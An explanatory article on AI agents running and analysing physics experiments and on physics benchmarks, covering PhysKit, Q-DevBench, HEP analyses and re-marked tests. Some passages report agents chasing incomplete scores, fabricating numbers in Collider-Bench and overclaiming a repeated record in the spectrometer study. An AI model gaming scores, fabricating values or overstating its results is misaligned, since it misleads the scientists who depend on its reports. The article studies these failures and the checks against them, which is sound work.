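The agent needed human advice in another of the three experiments. It had set the microwaves slightly off the spin's frequency, which shifts the frequency of the oscillation used to measure the dephasing time. It later corrected the setting by 0.6 megahertz. An error of that size would move an oscillation expected at 1.5 megahertz to 0.9 or 2.1 megahertz. The agent did not consider this error as an explanation until a person suggested it.

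The researchers then gave three models the records from five points in that experiment and counted how often they identified the calibration error. More reasoning generally helped. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the error in 16 of 100 attempts at the lowest reasoning setting, 55 at the second highest, and 49 at the highest.

More reasoning had the opposite effect when the models had to decide whether a noisy measurement contained a real signal. The test used 96 measurements, 72 of which had no signal. The models mistook noise for a signal in these percentages of cases:

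| Model | Data only, lowest reasoning | Data only, highest reasoning | With a calculation, lowest reasoning | With a calculation, highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 53.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.9 | 45.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the last two columns, the models also received basic facts about the equipment and had to calculate the expected signal before deciding. The facts alone reduced most of the error rates, and the calculation usually reduced them further. Without the calculation, a model can mistake a dip in brightness for a real signal, which should be much deeper.

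GPT-5.5 also did well without the calculation when it saw all 96 measurements together, probably because it could compare the dips with one another. An ordinary program could have done the job too, because a single threshold for dip depth separated every real signal from the noise. The researchers found that threshold after seeing the same 96 measurements, so it would need testing on new ones before a laboratory relied on it.

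## How results go wrong, and how they are checked

The language models that mistook noise in diamond for a signal misread accurate data. An agent can also fail earlier, by pursuing a score that leaves out part of what makes an experiment valid. In 2026 researchers measured how often agents make each mistake, mostly on simulated instruments, where the researchers knew the right answer.

### Scores that leave something out

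An agent that tunes an apparatus usually steers by a single number, and one number rarely covers everything that matters. In beam shaping, for example, a spatial light modulator turns a laser beam into a chosen pattern. Suppose the goal is four equally bright spots, and the score is the brightness of the dimmest spot divided by that of the brightest. With invented numbers, two settings of the modulator might compare like this:

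| Setting | Share of the light in each spot | Light outside the spots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 20, 25 and 25 percent | 10 percent | 0.8 |
| Second | 15 percent in all four | 40 percent | 1.0 |

The second setting gets a perfect score, but the spots have lost a third of their light. Agents made this kind of mistake in *OPERA*'s simulated beam-shaping task. The score did not fully account for light outside the intended region, so it could rise as light moved there.

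The researchers also gave agents two other simulated tasks. In one, a projector casts stripes on an object, and a program works out the object's shape from camera images. In the other, the agent measures the phase of light from an interference pattern. For every task, the researchers calculated how close the result came to a hidden reference, such as the object's true shape. The agents never received this number. They received the visible score and, in half of the comparison, residuals as well.

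A residual is a measured departure from a physical condition that a valid experiment should meet. A textbook phase measurement shows how one can reveal a fault without the right answer. The brightness at one point of an interference pattern is A + B cos(φ + δ), where φ is the unknown phase and δ is an extra phase that the experimenter adds. Let I₁ to I₄ be the readings at δ = 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The phase then follows from

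tan φ = (I₄ − I₂) / (I₁ − I₃)

and, whatever the phase is, the readings should also satisfy

I₁ − I₂ + I₃ − I₄ = 0

With A = 10, B = 6 and φ = 0, the readings are 16, 10, 4 and 10. If the laser brightens by 10 percent just before the last reading, that reading becomes 11. The first formula then gives a phase of 4.8 degrees instead of zero. The second gives −1, so an experimenter can tell that something went wrong without knowing the true phase.

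The main comparison covered 90 problems and 7,486 valid decisions. Three of the models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.7, worked on a smaller set of problems. The researchers counted a decision as misleading if the score rose by more than its usual variation between repeats while the hidden measure did not improve. They also varied the instruction, with these results:

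| Instruction to the agent | Misleading decisions, score only | Misleading decisions, score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Give priority to raising the score | 39.0 percent | 1.9 percent |

An agent can make these errors without cheating, because doing exactly what the score rewards leads to errors wherever the score is incomplete. The second instruction made the errors more frequent.

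In the stripe task, the score was often worse than no guidance and seems to have steered agents away from the best action. The researchers tested actions that agents had chosen, along with five alternatives to each, in copies of the simulation. Agents with only the score had picked the physically best action 2 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected from random choice. Agents with residuals had picked it 34 percent of the time. This check covered only three groups of problems in the stripe task.

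In a separate test, agents made misleading decisions 39.5 percent of the time with the score alone, 11.6 percent when they also received all the residuals combined into one number, and 2.3 percent when the residuals were listed separately. Three quarters of the improvement therefore came from including the missing information at all, even as a single number. Agents can also see what to fix from separate residuals, and they used less of their measurement budget when each residual had a name and a description of its physical meaning.

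The language model contributed much less than the residuals. Under familiar conditions, a simple program that received the same residuals and followed a fixed ranking of actions used slightly less of the budget than the agents did. The agents also had no advantage under these conditions over a form of Bayesian optimisation that accounts for physical limits. When conditions changed, the agents used less than the simple program, by 2.5 percent of the budget.

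The rates in the table depend on how much the scores left out, so they do not predict how often an agent would go wrong in another laboratory. The researchers also knew these tasks well enough to choose residuals that covered the gaps, but people cannot write a residual for a fault they have not thought of.

The researchers also ran smaller tests on real instruments. They took procedures that agents had chosen in simulation and ran them unchanged on three optical set-ups. In the stripe task, they compared the agent's procedure with a standard sequence of stripes, using three versions of the equipment and six repeats on each. On the main version, the agent's procedure needed an average of 60.0 percent of the allowed projections to reach the target accuracy, while the standard sequence needed 95.8 percent. The beam-shaping pattern was less successful. Its spots were 34 percent wider than the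 target, compared with 18 percent in simulation, and less than a fifth of the light reached the target region. No agent made decisions during these tests, so nobody yet knows how often a score would mislead an agent on real equipment.

### Strong measurement and weak analysis

An agent can score well and still draw the wrong conclusion from the data. Cai and colleagues tested both measurement and analysis in Q-DevBench, a set of 37 tasks from real experiments on materials such as graphene, magnets and superconductors. The agents used the InstrMCP notebook interface to control simulated instruments. When an agent set a voltage and asked for a reading, the program returned the value recorded in the real experiment, or an estimate if the setting fell between recorded points.

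The researchers tested ten combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Each attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. Another language model graded the results against a list of criteria for each task. A second grader marked a sample of 207 runs and gave the same overall mark, on a scale of 0 to 4, in 79 percent of them. Nearly all the other marks differed by one point.

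The agents met 70 to 83 percent of the measurement criteria, such as finding the instruments, setting up a sweep and plotting the data. They met only 28 to 46 percent of the analysis criteria, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right number.

One task shows why the second part is harder. The agent had to find the transition temperature of a thin superconductor. Near this temperature, the voltage grows as a power of the current, and the exponent equals 3 at the transition, so doubling the current there multiplies the voltage by 8. Suppose that doubling the current multiplies the voltage by 16 at 2.0 kelvin and by 4 at 2.4 kelvin. The exponents are then 4 and 2, so the transition is at roughly 2.2 kelvin. The sweeps needed are routine. But at high currents the material behaves like an ordinary conductor, and doubling the current only doubles the voltage. An agent that includes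 those readings in its fit will get too low an exponent, and therefore the wrong temperature, even though the data are good.

To find out why analysis went badly, the researchers repeated all 37 tasks without the measurements, giving the agents clean data files and asking only for the analysis. All nine retested combinations improved. Claude Opus 4.6 went from meeting 46% of the analysis criteria to 79%, and GPT-5.3-codex went from 44% to 81%. Even with clean data, both models failed to meet about a fifth of the criteria.

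The test separates the analysis from the rest of the experiment, but it does not show which part of the rest caused the trouble. An agent in the full task might have collected poor data, or it might have collected good data and then lost track of the physics after its input filled with tool calls and error messages. The clean files removed both problems at once. A useful next test would give each agent its own data in a fresh session. If the analysis improved, the long session was the problem, and a laboratory could get better results by handing the data to a new agent.

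Cai and colleagues published these results in November 2026 but tested older models, the newest of which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex. Several generations have followed, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. The measurement scores, however, probably overstate how well agents would do in a real laboratory, because the replayed data contain no drift or hysteresis and there is no penalty for waiting. An agent could pass every measurement task and still be unprepared for the drift that spoiled the first long run in Tokyo.

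Scores also depend on how difficult the tasks are. The researchers had a program generate 47 more tasks from published papers, and experts then reviewed the tasks. The average mark on these was 3.07 out of 4, compared with 1.88 on the tasks experts had developed. The generated tasks were mostly narrower and needed fewer judgements in sequence. A laboratory that tests an agent on easy, self-contained questions could therefore greatly overestimate how well the agent will handle a real investigation.

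### Agents that analysed real particle collisions

In particle physics, agents have completed much longer analyses on real data. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes six analyses that Claude Opus 4.8 carried out from short prompts and archived CERN data. Five used collisions recorded by ALEPH, a detector at an electron-positron collider that closed in 2000, and the sixth used data from the CMS detector. The agents planned each analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a report.

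The researchers compared nine of the resulting numbers with published values. Eight agreed to within two standard uncertainties. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard uncertainties too low, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand measurements. Physicists find this width by measuring how the collision rate rises to a peak and then falls as the collision energy increases. The agent had not fully corrected for how its selection of collisions behaved on the sides of the peak, so the peak looked too narrow.

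Agreement with a published result can also mean little when the uncertainty is large. In the CMS analysis, the agent measured how often Higgs bosons decay into particles called tau leptons, as a multiple of the rate that theory predicts. It got 1.20 ± 1.13, and the published value is 1.01 ± 0.41. The two agree well, but the agent's result is compatible with zero, which would mean no such decays. The agent's uncertainty is larger partly because the public data contain only some of the collisions that CMS used.

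These agents seem to have done much better than those in Q-DevBench. They used a newer model and had methods from the literature to follow. They also had far more time. A typical Q-DevBench run lasted less than ten minutes, while each of these analyses took about ten hours, including pauses when the team reached its usage limits.

Other agents reviewed the work at each stage. One reviewer received the physics question and the draft but not the team's guidelines, so that it would judge the draft like an outside referee. A program checked the plots for impossible values, such as a negative number of collisions, and no agent could overrule its most serious warnings. In one ALEPH analysis, a reviewer found that the draft overstated its disagreement with standard simulations because it oversimplified how the uncertainties were related. In the CMS analysis, a faulty test made every fit look nearly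 perfect. The agent replaced it with a standard test, which the main fit only narrowly passed.

The team also used blinding, a common safeguard in particle physics. Physicists choose and test their method before looking at the data that could contain the signal, so that the answer cannot influence the method. The agents could first look at a tenth of those data, and then a person had to approve the full analysis.

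The CMS analysis shows how blinding can weaken. The first result from the full data was 0.34 ± 1.20, which was lower than expected. After seeing it, the agent improved its estimate of the main background, using a measurement it had already made but had not included in the fit, and the result rose to 1.20. The new estimate was better justified, and the change was smaller than the uncertainty, but the agent might not have looked for a problem if the first result had been 1.20.

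One ALEPH analysis had no published value to compare with. It mapped the angles and momenta at which particles split off inside a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Moreno and colleagues believe this is the first such map from electron-positron collisions, and they present it as a candidate for other physicists to check. They also found that agents often correctly identified a weakness in their own work but did not fix it.

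Physicists were more closely involved in Badea and colleagues' *Agentic AI* (2026), which also used ALEPH data. The agents wrote and ran all the code to measure how strongly the particles from each collision line up along one direction, but physicists guided them and gave feedback after each attempt. This takes more of the physicists' time but makes mistakes less likely to carry over into later steps.

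### Hidden answers that change with every test

An agent that reproduces a published number may have remembered it. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by changing the correct answer. An agent gets up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program using one public set of simulated CMS data. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on 10 to 40 hidden data sets, depending on the task, each with different true values and slightly different detector behaviour. The real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV, but in one hidden data set it might be 115 GeV, so a program that relies on the remembered value will be wrong.

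The score also tests whether the agent is honest about its uncertainty. Let x be the program's answer, σ its stated uncertainty and t the true value. The penalty, compared with an analysis by experts whose uncertainty is σ_ref, is

ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (x − t)/σ

The first term lowers the penalty when the stated uncertainty is small, and the second raises it when errors are larger than the stated uncertainty. Suppose an agent's errors are typically the same size as the experts', but it claims half their uncertainty. Then z² averages 4, and the penalty is −0.69 + 1.5 = 0.81. The program's score is e raised to the power of −2 times the penalty, which gives 20 percent of the experts' score. Claiming twice the experts' uncertainty would give 53 percent, and stating the true uncertainty would give 100 percent. The full score also includes smaller penalties, such as one for a statistical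 model that fits the data badly.

Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60 percent of the experts' score over four tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 38 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 31 percent. A score of 60 percent means that the analysis is about as precise as the experts' would be with 60 percent of the data, provided the uncertainties are accurate and the other checks pass. Gemini beat the experts in some attempts at one task. These models are much newer than those in Q-DevBench, so analysis was still a weakness in late 2026. The two tests use different tasks, however, and their percentages are not comparable.

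Agents can also make numbers up. In *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to use public simulation software to rebuild published searches for new particles and predict how many collisions each search would select. On average, no agent reliably beat a physicist working with an agent. Some of the answers were in published papers, so a separate language model inspected each agent's files to check whether its numbers came from a simulation it had run. It flagged numbers as fabricated if the agent had copied them from a paper or typed in fallback values.

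### Frozen scores and traceable numbers

Many of these precautions appear in PhysKit, a framework that Reed and colleagues developed at the University of Maryland for their own experiments. It consists of 26 written procedures for agents, and ordinary programs enforce some of the rules.

Before a long run, PhysKit freezes the evaluator, the program that scores each attempt. The agent then tests it on cases with known outcomes and reproduces an existing result from start to finish. This catches a faulty evaluator before the agent spends two days optimising for it.

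During the run, the agent changes something, gets a score and records what it learned. The user's settings determine how much checking is done, which can include a review by a second agent that has not seen the first agent's reasoning. Reed and colleagues recommend using a different language model for the review, since it may notice errors that the first one misses. If a check refutes a result, a script prevents the agent from recording it as the best so far.

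PhysKit also records where each number came from, such as a paper, a calculation or a measurement. It stores the code, settings and data behind every attempt. When the agent writes its final report, it has to recalculate the important values from these files instead of copying them from its notes. A physicist who doubts a value can therefore trace it back and rerun the calculation.

On real instruments, PhysKit checks each request against the agreed limits and rejects any request that leaves out a setting. If it filled in a default instead, the experiment might run with a pulse length that the agent never chose. After each measurement, the data must pass a quality check before the evaluator scores them.

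### Six studies, one of them on live equipment

Reed and colleagues describe six uses of PhysKit. An agent controlled real equipment in only one:

| Study | What the agent worked with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a magnetic-resonance spectrometer | Live hardware | Frequency precision of about 1 hertz in ten minutes |
| Explaining the light from a defect in boron nitride | Recorded measurements | Squared error 61 percent lower than the group's published model |
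| Finding the directions of 2,178 tiny magnets from a blurred magnetic image | Recorded measurements | An estimated error rate below 2 percent |
| Improving a neural network that maps electric currents | Synthetic data | Average error 33 percent lower |
| Designing a microwave device to control spins | Simulation | Spins turn 2.7 times as fast as with the best early design |
| Finding pulse sequences that protect spins from disturbance | Simulation | Error 753 times lower than a published sequence, by the frozen score |

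The pulse study shows that an agent can find the weak point of a score it cannot edit. The evaluator simulated three interacting spins and calculated a fidelity F, which is 1 if the pulses cancel every unwanted change. The score was R = −ln(1 − F), so each extra point divides the error, 1 − F, by about 2.7. A sequence called W_rev scored 19.49, about 6.6 points above the published one, which makes its error 753 times smaller.

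The evaluator gave every spin the same frequency offset, but in a real material the offsets differ. When the researchers added random differences, W_rev became worse than the published sequence once the offsets varied by a quarter of the coupling strength between spins. Another sequence, B1, had scored only 16.17, but it beat the published one at every level of disorder they tried. If the researchers had relied on the frozen score alone, they would have chosen the wrong sequence for an experiment. Another 23 checks had already pointed to the problem. W_rev did better than B1 on only two of them, and the agent warned the researchers about this.

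In the boron nitride study, the agent had to explain how a defect's light changes over time after a laser pulse. It tested 101 models, each with its own set of energy levels and rates. A model with more levels can fit the same data better without being more accurate, so the agent also fitted promising models without the data from one laser power and checked whether they could predict it. It rejected six models that had set a new best score, five because they made worse predictions and one because it was physically inconsistent. The chosen model has eleven levels, but a family of fourteen-level models fits almost as well, and the researchers would need new measurements to decide between the two.

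The spectrometer study is the best evidence for how an agent handles a real apparatus. The device uses nitrogen-vacancy centres in diamond to detect the magnetic signal of hydrogen in less than a billionth of a litre of water. The agent received an ordered list of steps, the safety limits and basic facts about the apparatus, but none of the settings. It ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision. It took 3.2 hours to go from an uncalibrated device to its first scored measurement of the water. Reed and colleagues estimate that setting up the device by hand takes about ten hours of an expert's full attention.

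The score for this study was designed to be hard to exploit. Each experiment measured the hydrogen frequency several times, and the evaluator used either the spread of these readings or the uncertainty expected from the noise, whichever was larger. The agent therefore gained nothing from a few readings that happened to agree closely, and it could not ignore drift. The score also accounted for the experiment's duration, so the agent could not improve its score just by measuring for longer.

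The agent still claimed too much when it reported that it had repeated its record low uncertainty of 0.97 hertz. A separate audit recalculated all 34 scored experiments from the raw data and rejected the claim. The record was the luckiest of ten experiments with the same settings, whose uncertainties ranged from 0.97 to 2.1 hertz, with a median of 1.47. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments will produce many such records, so the median is a better guide to what the apparatus can do.

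The audit also found that the agent had stopped adjusting the spacing between pulses while the results were still improving. Drift limited 25 of the 34 scored experiments. The agent spent most of its last five hours testing whether one of its own steps for strengthening the hydrogen signal was causing the drift by changing the magnetic field. The test was inconclusive, and the run ended with 15 hours of the allowed time unused.

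People contributed a lot to the other studies. The pulse search stopped improving until a person told the agent to consult the literature. W_rev came from a separate language model that received a summary of the problem. In the microwave study, the researchers twice corrected the agent's understanding of the physics. They are still building the device, so its performance remains a prediction. The analysis of the tiny magnets took about a dozen runs and working sessions over two months, and the researchers and agents discussed it often.

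The studies show that agents using PhysKit can do useful work, but not how much PhysKit helped. Reed and colleagues write that they have not yet measured the framework's performance precisely, but that in their experience it reduces the time they spend redirecting agents and correcting their output. They do not report giving the same task to agents with and without the framework, and the models changed from study to study. The spectrometer run used Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which might have done well with simpler instructions. In tests by Ríos-García and colleagues, the software around the model made little difference.

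A fair test would run the same experiment several times with each arrangement and count both the false claims that reached the final report and the hours people spent checking. In all six studies, Reed and colleagues found that people still had to verify the results in detail, and this checking has generally replaced the technical work as the slowest part of a project.

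## The 94 percent figure, and whether AI can build new physical models

People had to check PhysKit's results because nobody knew the right answers in advance. Written physics tests come with answer keys, but a group of physicists, most of them at Yale, examined six such tests and found many faults in the questions, the keys and the marking. The 94 percent figure comes from this group.

### Marking six tests again

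A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32.3 percent on CritPt, a benchmark that specialists wrote to resemble their research. Physicists who used such models in their own work had a much better impression of them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to find out why. John Sous was a main contributor to the project, and Logan Wright was an adviser.

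The reviewers traced each apparent error to the model, the question or the grader, the program that compares an answer with the key. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, and each ball has weight P. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared how they were written and gave no marks.

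In another problem, the answer key was wrong. The answer was a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, but the key listed −√2. The question's author had made an arithmetic error, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 was correct. The reviewers counted an error against the model only if the question and the key were both sound.

The team removed the faulty questions from four of the benchmarks. In CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, specialists repaired faulty questions where possible. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a model magnet but did not specify which of two common ways of writing the spins it used. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a specialist added the missing formula.

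The team then tested the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, in percent, changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Original score | New mean@4 | New pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced exercises) | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 95.9 |
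| HLE-Physics (part of Humanity's Last Exam) | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 91.4 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 98.0 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 94.4 |

Mean@4 is the average share of correct answers over four attempts. Pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solved in at least one of the four. The original scores are also mean@4, except on CritPt, where they are averages over five attempts.

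### Right once or right every time

The newspapers' figure of up to 94 percent could be the mean@4 on PRISM-Physics (94.6 percent) or the pass@4 on CritPt (94.4 percent). CritPt is the more likely source, because 94.6 would round to 95 and The News International compares the 94.4 percent with the old CritPt score of about 32 percent. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the old score was an average over attempts, and the new average is 87.5 percent.

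The two measures can be far apart. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four is right is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p = ½, this is 93.75 percent. A model that has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would therefore have an expected mean@4 of 50 percent and an expected pass@4 of almost 94 percent.

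GPT-5.6 Sol was much more reliable than that. Its CritPt scores correspond to 189 correct answers in 216 attempts. Of the 27 wrong answers, 12 came from three questions it never solved and 9 from three it solved only once. The other 48 questions produced just 6 wrong answers, so the model solved most questions every time and missed a few nearly every time. Asking it again would rarely expose a mistake, and a physicist who got the same answer four times might take the agreement as confirmation.

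Pass@4 is a fair measure when a simple check can identify the successful attempt. If an agent fails three times to restore a laser's frequency and then succeeds, an instrument can confirm the success. But a physicist who has four different results for a calculation and no answer key has no simple way to tell which one, if any, is correct.

### How many errors were the model's

According to The News International, physicists reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six tests and found only 12 genuine errors by the model. Both numbers appear in the paper, but they cover only four of the tests. The paper's table for all six lists 19 model errors among 308 faults. The model's share is 4.8 percent on the four tests and 6.2 percent on all six. The extra 58 faults come from CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where the reviewers examined every question they took on, regardless of the model's answer. They could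 not count the grader's errors on those two tests because they had no original marks for individual answers.

Both percentages leave out the answers that the graders accepted, so neither is the model's error rate. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model also had up to five attempts before a question counted as wrong. Mean@4 is the better guide to how often the model fails.

How the team chose the questions also affects the new scores. On PRISM-Physics, the grader had accepted the model's answers to 26 questions and rejected its answers to 74. Of those 74 questions, the reviewers removed 26 as faulty and judged the model's answers to the other 48 correct. That left a test of 74 questions, all of which the model had already answered correctly once, so the 94.6 percent score measures how reliably it could do so again. Removing the 26 questions was fair if they really were faulty, but if a reviewer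 blamed a question for the model's own mistake, removing it raised the score.

Such mistakes probably did not change the overall result. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In most of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. On HLE-Physics, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model in 13 cases. Even if the model had been wrong in all 13 and the team had removed them all, restoring them would lower its score only from 78.7 to about 71 percent. However, the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them more sympathetic to the model's answers.

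On CritPt, changes to the questions explain little of the improvement. The team reviewed 56 of the 70 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on these before any repairs. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored about 66 percent on the full test, twice the published score. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the marking.

CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own. Each question had one reviewer, who could use AI tools but had to verify the result independently. If a reviewer and the model made the same mistake, the answer would count as correct. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt questions, and its Fable 5.1 model then averaged 88.4 percent. That test used a different model and different corrections, but its result makes it less likely that Yale's marking explains the high scores.

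### The questions it still missed

GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least three of four attempts on 45 of the remaining questions. Ansari and colleagues found that it often got the physics right but failed to answer the question as written. One problem required the sum of three numbers that describe the symmetry of particle diagrams. The model found all three, 48, 16 and 128, in every attempt, but then added their reciprocals, which gives about 0.09 instead of 192.

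Other answers were true only in some of the cases the question allowed. For one material, the model concluded that electrons would form a superconductor. But the question also allowed for electrons that cannot move between sites, and in that case the material cannot superconduct.

The model also applied correct principles where they did not hold. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path until one of them lands. The model used this fact to relate the fragments' landing places. But fragments can land at different times, so these places do not show where the centre of mass was at any one moment.

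An agent could make the same kind of mistake when interpreting a measurement, for example by including the high-current readings in Q-DevBench's superconductor task.

### What a test question leaves out

A problem is well-posed if its statement contains everything needed to determine one correct answer. Writing such problems is hard even for specialists, who left faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark. The Yale audit was limited to text-only questions with checkable final answers, and people then removed or repaired the faulty ones.

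An agent running an experiment has to work out which conditions matter without being told, and the benchmarks do not test that. For example, the answer to "Which pulse excites the rubidium atom most often?" can depend on whether the laser has drifted, how much stray light reaches the detector and which energy levels take part. In Tokyo, the missing information included the fact that somebody would switch on the room lights.

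Unlike a model taking a test, an agent in a laboratory can also measure whatever the question leaves out. The 94 percent figure could therefore overstate or understate how well a model would do in a laboratory. In Q-DevBench, older models analysed clean files far better than they completed whole experiments, which suggests that the figure is too high.

### Agents that work out the laws of a simulated world

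Взгляд reports that Sous expects AI to do very well on any clearly defined problem, perhaps better than the best experts. But he told journalists that physics becomes interesting when people encounter something confusing and build a model to explain it, a process he called "very artistic". Such a model is a simplified account of which quantities matter and how they affect one another. The thulium researchers did this on a small scale when their condensate stopped growing and they guessed that atoms were colliding in threes.

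Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, tested part of this ability by asking an agent to find the equations that govern how a simulated system changes. The agent chose the starting conditions, observed the results, and wrote its own programs to analyse them. Its instructions contained general research advice but nothing about the particular system.

A simple case with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose an object moves along a line, and the agent guesses that it behaves like a weight on a spring with some friction. Its acceleration at position x and velocity v would then be

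a = −αx − βv

The agent releases the object at rest from x = 1 and measures an acceleration of −4, so α = 4. It then starts the object at x = 0 with a velocity of 1 and measures −0.5, so β = 0.5. The equation predicts an acceleration of −8 for a release from rest at x = 2, but the agent measures −14, so the equation is wrong. Adding a term −γx³ accounts for both releases, with α = 3 and γ = 1. Since two measurements can always determine two unknown numbers, the agent needs another test. It can release the object from rest at x = 3, where the new equation predicts −36.

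If the agent had never tried x = 2, it would have accepted the wrong law. Choosing the experiments and analysing them with code also mattered in the real study. A language model given plots from randomly chosen starting conditions and no tools could not find the correct equations.

The agent, which used GPT-5 Pro, made five attempts at each mechanical system. These systems included sets of particles that pulled on one another, with some of the particles hidden from the agent. It found the correct equations at least once for all but two. It made six attempts at each of several systems of waves and fields, and succeeded at least once with all but one. The longest explorations took over an hour and a half, which Nägele and Marquardt estimate is less than an expert would usually need.

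The agent did worst on systems unlike any in the literature, such as a particle moving through an arbitrary force field. It sometimes settled on a type of model early and kept it even when it fitted the data poorly. When all its attempts had failed, it often chose the equation that gave the right kinds of motion over the one that fitted the data best. A physicist might well do the same, since an equation with the right general behaviour can be a better starting point.

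The agent built models by guessing, testing and revising, much as a physicist would, so Sous's distinction is too sharp if it means that AI can only solve problems and never build models. But people had already done much of the simplifying by telling the agent what kind of equation to look for and giving it the relevant quantities to observe. PhysKit's agent used real data to model a defect in boron nitride, but its candidate models were likewise all of one kind, sets of energy levels and rates. Neither agent had to invent a new kind of quantity, as physicists did when they introduced fields or entropy.

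A study from New York University Abu Dhabi comes closer to that step. Middle East AI News' *AI rediscovers the Laws of Particle Physics from raw data* reports that fairly simple learning programs found the organising principles of particle physics in data from the 1950s and 1960s, without any built-in theory. But the researchers knew which principles had turned out to matter, and finding a pattern that people can already recognise is easier than deciding that an unfamiliar one is important.

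### Forty-nine of fifty unpublished problems

The first half of Sous's position, that AI will excel at well-defined problems, soon received strong support. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 problems with unpublished answers from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day without AI. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with internet access, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. Without the internet it solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

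One problem concerns a black hole in four-dimensional space-time. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at points where the usual method fails. This took Suvrat Raju, one of the paper's authors, about a day. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Astra initially scored nearly 90 percent, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. When the researchers asked about its mistakes, the model attributed them to errors in the experts' solutions. The experts checked and agreed, as the reviewers at Yale had with many of their answer keys. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day and gets comments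 on almost all of them.

The team ran the full test only once, so Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 89 percent. Its one failure was on a task that resembled model-building, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. But the solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question, so this is weak evidence of a general difficulty with such tasks.

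Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which physicists extend a known result by known methods. Before physicists can start calculating, they need a theory, a good question about it and a way to turn the question into mathematics. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that by the time he has something to calculate, he is about 95 percent finished.

Raju does not plan a second version of the test, because the contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. *PHYRD* (2026), another new benchmark, requires more than a final answer. It has 63 problems about deriving published results and 43 about what happens under changed theoretical conditions. The remaining failures involved the structure of the theory and missing arguments as well as algebra. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical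 physics. It includes only problems whose proposed solutions people can check fairly clearly, so even this test leaves out the confusing situations that Sous has in mind.

### Whether physics will follow mathematics

AI had solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics by November 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. That month, The New York Times published *A.I. Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* by Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller. The article opens with Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College who was hurrying to finish a project before AI could do it. 聯合新聞網's *紐時賞析／AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎* reprints this part in English.

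Optimists can point to how quickly the models have improved. About six months before the interviews in Understanding AI, Raju gave a leading model one of his unpublished problems, and it failed. By September 2026 the best models were solving about 60 percent of the collection, and Astra soon solved nearly all of it. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had already guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in two weeks instead of the usual year. He wrote in Anthropic's *vibe physics* that the model was too sloppy to work without an expert and that AI was not yet doing science from start to finish. By November, physicists were using models several versions newer.

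Schwartz also argues that machines are improving quickly and people are not. According to Physics World, he told an audience that language models were growing about tenfold a year, and suggested that a theory of everything might be as far beyond people as chess is beyond cats. The number of adjustable values in a model is a poor measure of intelligence, so the tenfold figure is weak evidence, but his argument does not depend on it. If some theories are too complicated for people to discover, a system that can handle longer equations and remember more might find them, even without a physicist's artistic sense.

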